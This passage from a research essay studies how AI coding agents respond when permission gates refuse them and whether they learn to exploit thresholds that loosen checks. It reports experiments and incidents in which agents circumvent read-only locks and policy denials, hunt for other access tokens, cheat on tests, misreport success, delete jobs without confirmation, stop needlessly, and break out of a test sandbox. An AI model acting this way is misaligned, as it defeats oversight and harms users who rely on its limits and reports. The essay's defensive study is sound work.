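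Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly find a strategy that earns some reward, GRPO reinforces it, and they never discover the safe policy. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it, and finer feedback on individual steps made no difference. The same could happen with an escape hatch. A model that finds a permitted route early may never discover the relaxation, while one that starts by resubmitting commands may never look for the permitted route. The experiments used toy puzzles, and Çağatan and Zhao have not shown that the result carries over to coding agents.

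In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned only from a person's feedback on actions the person had seen, so unsupervised actions produced no training signal. After 50 queries in the supervised version of the puzzle, the agent moved to the unsupervised one. It kept to the desired route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. The supervisor's absence was unfamiliar to the agent, which occasionally confused it but gave it nothing to exploit. An agent trained without a hatch would be in a similar position until it learned of the hatch some other way.

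### Algorithms that adapt

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to any rule that changes an agent's action before it takes effect, including rules that inspect the agent's whole policy. They show that the outcome depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises. Leike and colleagues had suspected that it depends on whether an algorithm learns from the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or can learn about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa, which uses the action its current policy would have chosen, is a counterexample because it learns from the policy it is following and still ignores interventions.

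In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm gave the same result every time.

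| Algorithm | What it learned | Reward | Disables an off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose reality and try to cheat in both places | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to cheat in both places | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action actually taken | Stay in the simulation and cheat there | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality | 3 | Yes |

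Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that affects its current action. Evolution strategies adapt to both. They try many variations of a policy and move towards those with the highest total reward, without assuming anything about how the reward arises. Langlois and Everitt point out that every black-box search works this way. Developers who compare finished models by completion rate are also running a black-box search, so their choices can favour an agent that exploits a gate even if the training algorithm would have ignored it.

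In this experiment, Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that earned the least, because the supervisor could easily see that they were cheating. But ignoring interventions has a drawback, because the same two algorithms also failed to avoid a bottle of whisky that made their later moves unreliable. They planned as if the whisky would not affect them.

GRPO is probably one of the algorithms that adapt, because it compares the total reward of whole attempts and reinforces those that went past the threshold if they scored higher. How the harness records a refusal also matters. Langlois and Everitt note that even Q-learning adapts when the designer records the action the agent proposed and treats the intervention as a consequence of that action. They also cite Saunders and colleagues, who reported that an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

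### Refusals change what comes next

Even without further training, a refusal can change what an agent proposes next. Ray proves that this can make a reviewer's error rates misleading. For example, suppose two systems each propose two actions, and the reviewer's scores give no information about danger. In both systems, the first action is a violation half the time, and if the gate allows it, the second is always harmless. The two systems therefore produce identical records without a gate.

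If the gate blocks the first action, however, the second is still harmless in system A but is a violation half the time in system B. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first action in both systems and also the second in system B. On average it blocks 0.5 harmless actions in system A and 1 in system B. The reviewer's scores and the ungated records were the same for both systems, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

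Ray also works through a small example of retries, with probabilities chosen for illustration. The reviewer first gives a high or a low score, and a blocked agent then proposes a second action. The second action gets the same score either way, but it is dangerous 60% of the time after a blocked high score and 2% of the time after a blocked low one. If at most 5% of episodes may end badly, a gate that also uses the first score blocks 0.55 harmless actions per episode on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number. In such a case, a retry after a blocked high score deserves closer scrutiny, but a relaxation would give it less.

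Ray tested whether blocking changes what real agents do by running an agent with and without a gate on the same 389 combinations of a task and a planted attack. Using the same combinations matters because attacks succeed much more easily on some than on others. When the gate was strict, 34 attacks succeeded only in the runs without it and 5 only in the runs with it. For a more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

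Some attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. Ray attributes these to blocking, which can steer an agent onto a different path. Some may be noise, since the model's output varied slightly between runs even at its most predictable setting. Running the ungated version twice would show how often the outcome changes on its own. The experiment involved no training, so it shows how refusals affect an agent within a session, but not what the agent would learn from them over many sessions.

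### A test with random thresholds

A developer can test for learned triggering by varying k and checking whether the agent's retries vary with it. The developer would train copies of one model in harnesses that differ only in the hatch. For some copies the hatch would open after k blocks, with k set at random to two, four or six, and one group would train without a hatch. All the copies would then attempt the same tasks, in which a forbidden action looks like the quickest way to finish. The tasks should run in a sandbox where the action can do no harm.

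During the test, the hatch should stay closed for every copy. If it opened, even an agent that hadn't learned the rule would stop retrying just past k, because its action had passed. With the hatch closed, an agent that has learned the rule should keep trying until just past its training threshold and then often give up.

The main measure is the share of episodes that reach attempt k + 1, compared between copies trained with and without a hatch. If that share is 10% without a hatch and 20% with one, about 200 episodes per arm give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for three comparisons raises the number to about 270. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 episodes per arm even without the correction, so a small test can miss a modest effect.

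The point at which retries stop helps to separate the explanations.

| What the agent has learned | Expected attempts with the hatch closed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about hatches, but it takes refusals for temporary faults | Similar in all arms |
| Retrying pays, but not after how many blocks | More attempts in the arms with a hatch, without a sharp drop |
| The threshold in its own training harness | A sharp drop after attempt 3, 5 or 7, depending on the arm |
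| A published threshold of three | A sharp drop after attempt 4 in every arm |

The last row is why a test should vary k instead of using only a product's real threshold. If every copy stopped after the fourth attempt, a test with k fixed at 3 could not show whether the copies had learned to do so from the harness or from the documentation.

With a finished model, the developer can test inference within a session. They could state a randomly chosen threshold in the harness's documentation in some sessions and omit the rule in others, or they could let the hatch work on early tasks and close it on later ones. To look for selection, they could run the test on the model versions they rejected as well as the one they released.

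Several precautions would make the results easier to trust. The refusal message must be the same in every arm and must not mention a count. The developer should use many different tasks instead of repeating a few, and each task should appear in every arm, as in Ray's experiment. The developer also needs several training runs per threshold, because results can vary between runs. In Çağatan and Zhao's absent-supervisor experiment, one of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model stalled while the other two learned.

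The tasks also need to look real. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the fake one, trying tricks to earn more reward. An agent that recognised the test could therefore retry more than it would in real use, or less if it expected the testers to penalise retries. The 2026 work on danger signals is a starting point because it turns the grid puzzles into realistic scenarios, including a deployment pipeline and a database migration.

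Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts, because an agent can appear well behaved by accident. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the off-switch puzzle, one of the larger models scored very well on the hidden measure because it never tried to disable the interruption, but its reasoning showed it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

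## What agents have done when blocked

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of that kind, but developers and researchers have reported a good deal about how agents respond to refusals and other obstacles. The table sorts this evidence into three grades.

| Grade | What the agent does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Tries again, or finds a route that the rules permit | The check allows a later action |
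| Circumvention | Seeks the refused result by other means | The agent tries to get the same result through another tool, login or file |
| Triggering | Keeps trying because refusals loosen the check | The agent gives up sooner if it never had a hatch to learn from |

Only triggering involves an escape hatch. Circumvention is still relevant because an agent that treats a refusal as something to get past might also learn to keep trying until a gate gives way. But an agent that can bypass the gate has less need to do that.

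### Recovery after a refusal

The main figure from real use comes from OpenAI, which reports that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Trębacz and colleagues don't break down the remaining cases, although their snapshot shows that some ended with a question to the user. Their reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss a workaround that stayed inside.

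*LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails with formally verified rules, counted an agent as recovering if it met the missing requirement, for example by looking up the user or getting a confirmation, and then reissued the call. Agents recovered from 5.5% of denied actions after a bare refusal and 9.1% when the refusal came with feedback. These rates are far below OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI counts any acceptable solution, including one that drops the refused action. Some of the models *LEANGUARD* tested were also very small.

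In the same experiment, the smallest model named, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when given bare refusals, or about 1.9 attempts per action. At most 65 of those actions can have reached three attempts, because each would account for at least two of the 130 repeats. With feedback, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, and at most 20 reached three attempts. A limit of three consecutive refusals could still have been reached more often than this, because it also counts blocks on different actions.

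Some agents stop even when nothing prevents them from continuing. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents were asked to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access, although the login still worked. Claude Code agents stopped even when told in their instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check, because they gave more weight to the notice. The task was trivial, though, and an agent that has spent five hours on a migration may respond differently.

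### Circumvention in real use

Trębacz and colleagues leave approval to a separate agent because, they argue, task training pressures an agent to treat approval as an obstacle. They did not measure that pressure, and they don't report how often Codex tries to game the reviewer, so outsiders can't tell how often a denial leads to such an attempt.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent retried a deploy command with verification switched off. In another, Anthropic reports that an agent hit an authorisation error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Both cases are circumvention. Anthropic chose them to illustrate what its classifier is meant to block, so they don't show how often agents do this.

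In a third, more mixed case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the harness prompted the user to decide what to do. The original obstacle was a technical failure, so the agent had not defied anybody when it chose the public site. Anthropic also describes the classifier blocking a mass shutdown of running jobs and a grant of full administrative rights where the user had asked for read-only billing access. After each of these three blocks, the agent recovered by finding a safer path or checking with the user.

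Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs). The attempts served the user's task, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

One of these attempts is the closest published case to triggering, because the model was investigating the check itself. A classifier that checks proposed code changes had wrongly blocked an early version of the model, which then set out to test the classifier, find what had caused the block and work around it. But the model was looking for input that would pass, and more refusals would not have made the classifier more likely to approve a change.

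In another case, a near-final version couldn't open a web page with the permitted tool and used one that its instructions had ruled out. It cited the rule in its reasoning, argued that the rule didn't apply, and went ahead without telling the user. Anthropic examined the episode with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would view its action, although this was not a training run. This is consistent with habits from training carrying over into real use, but a single episode can't establish that they do.

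An agent can also treat an approval requirement as already satisfied. In one of Anthropic's test sessions, Opus 5 received a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything. It took the user's earlier request to clean up a batch as confirmation and deleted all 120 jobs.

Anthropic reports a similar rate for Claude Fable 5.1, under 0.01% of completions. In some cases the model worked around classifiers or broken permission hooks, and it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

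These rates are shares of all completions, most of which do not follow a refusal. If, hypothetically, one completion in 1,000 followed a refusal, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model attempted circumvention after as many as 10% of refusals.

Rates per session look much higher than rates per completion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and misrepresented success in about another 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, a session of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one case. The per-session and per-completion figures may therefore be compatible, although they cover different behaviours and users.

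METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

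One such incident became public in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This was circumvention on a large scale, since the agents were supposed to work out the answers inside the test environment.

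### Locked files and refused tools

Incident reports rarely include the occasions when an agent met an obstacle and behaved well. Experiments can measure both.

*Door's Locked, Try the Window* gave coding agents ordinary bugs to fix in FastAPI, a widely used web framework, but made a file they needed to change read-only. The agents found this out only when they tried to write to the file. The locked file contained the faulty source code in five tasks and a test that required the faulty behaviour in three. No legitimate fix could make the test pass, so every pass counted as circumvention. The desired response was to report the locked file and stop.

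| Agent | Circumvention, source code locked | Circumvention, test locked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 89% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 99% | 94% |

In nearly every run, the agent first tried to change the file's permissions. When the operating system blocked the change, the agent switched to another approach. Most of the resulting fixes were logically correct but took effect through a channel the lock didn't cover. The lower rates in the last column may reflect partial credit, because when only the test was locked, an agent could repair the source code and honestly report that the test still failed.

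Both Claude models still circumvented the block 100% of the time on the tasks with locked source code when they were instructed not to edit read-only files. In some runs, the model interpreted the instruction narrowly, as a ban on editing the file but not on changing its effect. Only an instruction to stop and report the problem reliably reduced circumvention to zero.

The rates depend heavily on task details. When the user pasted an error log instead of describing the bug, the rate at which GPT-5.4 circumvented the lock on source code fell from 99% to 10%. In a second codebase, it never circumvented the lock on three of four tasks but did so in 95% of runs on the fourth. The table therefore shows that these agents can behave this way very consistently, but not how often they do so in general.

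A failed write also doesn't show why the lock exists, so an agent might take it for a fault. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a fault from a deliberate block. In each of its 43 scenarios, one tool call fails and a second tool could produce the same effect. The failure message states that policy forbids the action, reports a technical fault or gives no reason. An agent should switch tools after a fault but not after a denial. In some runs the agent also sees a recovery hint, which is a sentence suggesting another tool. Developers often add such hints to error messages to help agents work around faults.

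Across nine models and 23,056 runs, agents could mostly tell a denial from a fault when there was no hint. Seven of the models reached the forbidden result after 3% to 30% of denials. A one-sentence hint raised that range to 46% to 100%. In the 24 high-risk scenarios, which included exporting all customer records, agents bypassed 62% of the denials that carried a hint.

Lian and colleagues reproduced the effect with real agent software. The user asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night, and the harness blocked this under the organisation's policy. When the refusal message included a hint, the model put the list there in 9 of 10 runs and told the user that the vendor could collect it. Without the hint, it never put the list there. In all nine runs it used a tool that the hint hadn't mentioned, so the hint may have worked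 more by suggesting that continuing was acceptable than by showing the model how to do it.

In public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, at least 62 of 403 distinct denial messages pointed to another way to continue.

The difference between 3–30% after an explained denial and 40–100% after an unexplained lock suggests that how an agent learns of a block matters a great deal, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. Still, an agent that mistakes a refusal for a fault has an innocent reason to keep trying, and its attempts can trip a counter even if it knows nothing about the rule.

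### Tasks with no honest solution

Research on reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure) covers a wider range of obstacles. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test might check for 5. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

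GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the output needed to pass.

An unpassable test resembles a gate that refuses every attempt. Agents in the experiment normally had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Repeated failure therefore seems to lead some agents to circumvent the test rather than keep trying to fix their solution.

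Giving agents a way to stop had a much larger effect on some models. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could flag it for a person, which ended the run immediately. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the earlier inequality, this option is a permitted alternative with some value V. But Zhong and colleagues did not train the models with the option, so the experiment shows how models respond when offered it, not what they would learn if rewarded for using it.

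Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but did not stop the other methods. Stricter instructions also helped, reducing GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the short problems with contradictory tests.

Forbidding particular methods can also lead models to cheat in other ways. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. In the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests, all five frontier models cheated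 and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Agents have shown similar behavior before. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 evaluation of AI research tasks, in which o3 tampered with the function that reported the time to fool the scoring software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, reports that METR later found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of tasks called MirrorCode. It also mentions a case that did involve a block. When the developers of the Qwen models disabled certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

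The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows a selection of the 20 models, and some of the rates come from InternetUA's reporting.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
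| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

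Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Chance could therefore change the order of the models at the top, but it could not plausibly explain a gap as wide as that between 0.8% and 62.8%. Developers train all of these models to complete tasks, so such training evidently does not make frequent cheating unavoidable.

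A low score on this benchmark suggests that a model rarely cheats when it meets obstacles in general. It doesn't show what the model would do after a gate refuses it for the third time, because the published rate combines many kinds of cheating and doesn't report responses to gates separately.

### No known case of learned triggering

As of early December 2026, there is no known published experiment or incident in which an agent learned to run up a counter, exhaust a timer or cause a lockout because doing so loosened a check. In all the findings above, agents either recovered from the block or circumvented it. The exception that Cursor's Composer learned to set off was part of its training pipeline, not of a permission check.

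Agents may exploit escape hatches very rarely or not at all. Working around a gate is often quicker than waiting for it to relax, and the agents that encountered a read-only file changed their approach instead of repeating the refused step. Some hatches also offer agents no benefit. For example, tripping Codex's circuit breaker only ends the agent's own turn.

Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training offers some support for this reading. Anthropic used AI models to summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning and look for unusual behaviour. The review found some cases of the model working around restrictions, but very few in which it retried an identical failed action many times. However, three refusals are enough to reach Claude Code's threshold, and a series that short might not stand out in a summary. An agent that varied its requests also wouldn't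 be repeating an identical action. And if the training environments had no escape hatch, the model couldn't have learned to trigger one there.

It is also possible that nobody has tested whether agents exploit rules that give way when they are blocked. The closest experiment is probably *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which tests whether agents retry a tool call that has timed out. The agent can't tell whether the call took effect, so a retry might complete the task or duplicate the action. The experiment has no reviewer and no rule that changes after several attempts.

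The table shows what an agent could gain in these experiments by repeating the step that failed.

| Experiment | Obstacle | What repetition can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| *Door's Locked, Try the Window* | A read-only file | Nothing, because the lock stays |
| Lian and colleagues | A policy denial | Nothing, because the policy stays the same |
| Zhong and colleagues | A test that contradicts the instructions | More feedback, but the test stays the same |
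| *LEANGUARD* | A rule with a missing requirement | Approval once the agent meets the requirement |
| Liu and colleagues | A timed-out tool call | A completed action or a duplicate |

Since no obstacle in the table relaxes after repeated attempts, none of these experiments could have detected triggering, however common it is.

Incident reports would probably miss it too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports and sorts them into categories such as unauthorised access (237 reports) and test tampering (45). None of the listed categories covers persisting until a check loosens, so such a case might be filed under overeagerness (1,566 reports). Users may also see nothing to report. If an agent deliberately triggered three refusals in Claude Code, the user would see the approval prompt that the harness is supposed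 to show after three refusals.

Irrelevant details can change how often agents retry. Liu and colleagues found that two OpenAI models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. Changing only the label of a second identifier changed how often GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, reused the correct identifier for a retry, from 10 of 40 decisions to 39 of 40. A company searching its own logs would therefore need to be careful, because a difference in retry rates between two products could come from the wording of their refusals.

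How much the lack of reports should count depends on how likely a report would be. Let d be the chance that, if learned triggering existed, somebody would have detected it and published the case by now. If there are no false reports, then

odds(exists | no report) = odds(exists) × (1 − d)

Someone who was 50% confident that agents exploit escape hatches would, after finding no known cases, drop to about 9% if d, the probability that a case would be known if agents did this, were 0.9, but only to 47% if d were 0.1. d is probably closer to 0.1, because none of these experiments included a hatch that could open and the incident collections have no category for the behaviour. The lack of known cases therefore probably reflects a lack of tests, and is weak evidence that agents don't exploit hatches.

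The randomised test proposed earlier would give the clearest answer, but Anthropic could start with records it may already have. In Claude Code, a third consecutive block brings up a prompt if a user is present. Unattended runs have no such prompt. Under the March 2026 design, the harness ended the run at the third block, and under the rule that replaced it, the action stays blocked. If agents had learned to seek the prompt, they should go from a first block to a third more often in attended sessions than in unattended ones. The comparison would have to match similar tasks, and it would work only if the agent could tell whether a user was present.

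## Ways to keep agents working without loosening the limit

An operator can remove the incentive to trigger a relaxation without first finding out whether agents respond to it. Like Paxos and Raft, the harness can respond to repeated refusals without changing which actions are permitted, so an agent gains nothing by collecting them. The operator still has to decide how to handle the blocked work, and each option has a drawback.

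### Stop with an honest report

The harness can end the work and have the agent tell the user what happened. When Codex interrupts a turn, however, the user gets a warning from the harness instead of a report from the agent. A useful report includes the refused action, the rule behind the refusal, the finished work and the decision the user has to make. Offering a way to stop also greatly reduced cheating by some models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

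However, some agents stop too early. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create an issue and write a report in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code, while the test software injected faults. An agent that tried to finish with steps outstanding could get another turn. One group then received a neutral message, while the other received a list of unfinished steps with advice, including an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step stayed blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs in the neutral group and 57.4% in the advised group.

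In 20 matched pairs, only the agent in the neutral group succeeded. Each time, the advised agent hit a rate limit lasting one or five seconds and reported failure without making another call. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none. The advice had several parts, so Gupta can't attribute the worse results to the instruction to stop. Still, it seems sensible to ask for a report only after a refusal and to let the agent wait out temporary faults. The harness can distinguish refusals from faults because it issues the refusals.

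An agent's report can also be false, and some agents in real sessions have misrepresented their success. The harness can attach its own list of refused actions to the report. It can also inspect the result, as Gupta's software did by checking the files and issues in GitLab.

### Explain the refusal and suggest a safer route

An agent that knows why the reviewer refused an action doesn't have to guess what to change. Suppose the reviewer objected to one of five features of a request, and the agent, not knowing which, changes one at a time in random order. It gets three refusals on average, including the first, and in 60% of cases it reaches the limit of three that Claude Code and Codex both use. If the reviewer names the feature, the agent gets only the first refusal.

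Measured gains are smaller. In *LEANGUARD*, naming the violated rule and adding a hint cut total blocked calls from 983 to 719. Average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, compared with 72.7% for agents with no guard. The largest model did worse with the feedback, but that may be due to chance because each task ran only once per condition. Cursor's reviewer also returns an explanation. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

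Explaining a refusal helps a blocked agent, but an attacker who is steering the agent can also use the explanation to learn what to change. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) examines this conflict for human users, who need more help when permissions depend on circumstances such as the time of day. It describes a system called Know, which gives users feedback on how to obtain access and uses a second policy to limit what that feedback may disclose about the access policy.

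Uninformative access denials can also weaken security. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators resolve access denials, and argue that such denials push them into trial and error, which often ends with them granting too much access.

Claude Code's refusals usually give only the name of the matched rule. This reveals little, because anyone can print the default rules. To help an honest agent, an operator could also name the missing approval or the permitted destinations, while leaving out the cues that made the reviewer suspicious.

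Suggesting an alternative requires more care. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested messages that told agents a tool had failed and listed substitutes. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, and agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases. But Lian and colleagues found that after a policy denial, rather than a tool failure, such hints made agents much more likely to produce the forbidden result by other means. A refusal should therefore include only alternatives that lead to a permitted result.

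*LEANGUARD* includes software that can find a permitted alternative to a refused call. It searches a fixed set of edits to the call, keeps those that still serve the user's purpose, and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the software can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It repaired 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by wrong values, typically in two milliseconds. The live system doesn't use this search yet, and many refused actions have no smaller version.

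How the harness delivers a message also matters. In tests of 13 open models, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that the same feedback led to different behaviour depending on where the harness placed it and how much of the failed exchange it kept. No arrangement worked best for every model, so operators should test the wording and placement with the agent they use.

### Park the action and do other work

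The harness can put a refused action aside while the agent works on something else. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one mechanism. A workflow creates a token that identifies the request, then pauses. A separate application shows the request to a reviewer and returns the decision with the token. The application, not the reviewer, holds the credentials needed to resume the workflow. If nobody answers in time, the workflow can notify someone else or fall back to a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the action.

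Setting a blocked task aside while waiting for an answer helps only if the agent has other work that doesn't depend on that answer. Otherwise the agent either sits idle or builds on a guess that may be wrong.

The approval can also become outdated. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and the state of the data at the time, and accepts it only once. If the data change, the user has to confirm again.

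Parked requests also pile up. If ten agents each park five requests overnight, someone has to review 50 prompts in the morning, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after reviewing that many prompts. The harness should merge duplicate requests and withdraw those the agents no longer need.

### Ask a reviewer who knows more

A different reviewer can correct a mistaken refusal without loosening the standard if they have information the original reviewer lacked. AWS advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences as well as the proposed action. However, the agent's reasoning could persuade a person to approve, and Anthropic withholds it from its classifier because of that risk. Facts that the harness has looked up itself are safer. In *LEANGUARD*, for instance, an agent can't satisfy a rule by stating that the customer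 has agreed.

Codex gives users a narrow way to override its reviewer. OpenAI says a user can select one action to approve from a list of up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, and the reviewer checks the retry too. It takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The user has to open this list, so an agent can't bring it up by collecting refusals. The repeated review also gives some protection against a careless approval. In the earlier example, a dangerous command had a 90% chance of running when three blocks handed it to a person like Anthropic's testers. If a reviewer then rejected half of the commands those people approved (an invented share), the chance would fall to

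0.295 + 0.705 × 0.864 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

OpenAI doesn't publish the real share. An approval can also cover much more than one retry, since OpenAI's setup lets users approve a type of action for the rest of the session.

Claude Code limits which rules a user's approval can override. Its classifier applies hard-deny rules first, and neither configured exceptions nor anything the user says in conversation can override them. By default, these rules block sending data to outsiders. Production deploys fall under soft-deny rules by default. According to Anthropic, a user can override soft-deny rules only by naming the exact action, for example by asking the agent to "force-push this branch".

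A hard deny also stops the occasional legitimate upload. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Running it themselves is safer, because leaving auto mode means the classifier no longer checks the agent's other actions, and it restores any broad permission rules the user wrote earlier. A developer's own exception can lift a soft deny the organisation has set. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a centrally managed deny rule, which the harness applies before the classifier runs.

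### Slow down or tighten after each block

A harness can make each retry harder, as login systems do with waits that grow after every failure. But delays help mainly when they give somebody time to notice, so on their own they achieve little against an agent that nobody is watching. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles after each refusal, an agent that begins at 1 a.m. still gets nine attempts before 7 a.m. With an independent 11% chance of passing on each attempt, the agent gets at least one through 65% of the time.

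Stricter review after a block makes each retry less likely to pass. For instance, Claude Code's classifier could drop its lenient second stage after a block. At the March rates, a dangerous action would then have a 17% chance of passing on the first attempt and 6.6% on each retry. If attempts were otherwise independent, at least one of three would pass 28% of the time, compared with 43% if the chance stayed at 17%. If the harness could halve the chance after every block, the overall chance of the action passing would never exceed about 30%, however often the agent tried.

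Stricter review after a refusal causes more false blocks for honest agents, because the first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. If strict review continued until 20 actions in a row had passed, an agent doing only harmless work would need about 58 actions on average to get out, and would be falsely blocked about five more times. If five in a row were enough, it would need about seven actions on average and would usually not be falsely blocked again. Strict review should therefore be brief and cover only actions similar to the refused one.

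### Widen the safe area in advance

If the reviewer keeps refusing harmless actions for the same reason, the operator can fix the cause. In Claude Code, an administrator or user can describe the company's code repositories, storage and internal services in ordinary prose, and the classifier then trusts them as places to send data, but not as places to delete things. For Codex, OpenAI suggests adding specific folders the agent may write to and allowing precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that begins with "python".

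Widening differs from a relaxation because a person sets a general rule while no particular action is waiting, and the rule doesn't depend on how often the agent has been refused. The distinction is less sharp in Claude Code, which, after several blocks, offers to draft a description of the user's environment. The draft is based partly on hosts and storage names from commands the agent ran in recent sessions. The user can only accept or discard the whole draft, so they should check it for destinations they don't recognise and edit the saved settings if necessary.

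Standing approvals need similar limits. AWS calls them a useful escape valve for routine work and advises restricting each one to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource. High-risk operations should be ineligible for standing approval, or the approval should need regular reconfirmation. Operators should be able to audit and revoke every approval. AWS rejects wildcard approvals because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

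This approach takes preparation, and the effects of a mistake last longer than those of a single careless approval. It also doesn't help when the reviewer was right to refuse an action.

### Deliberate blocking and frustrated users

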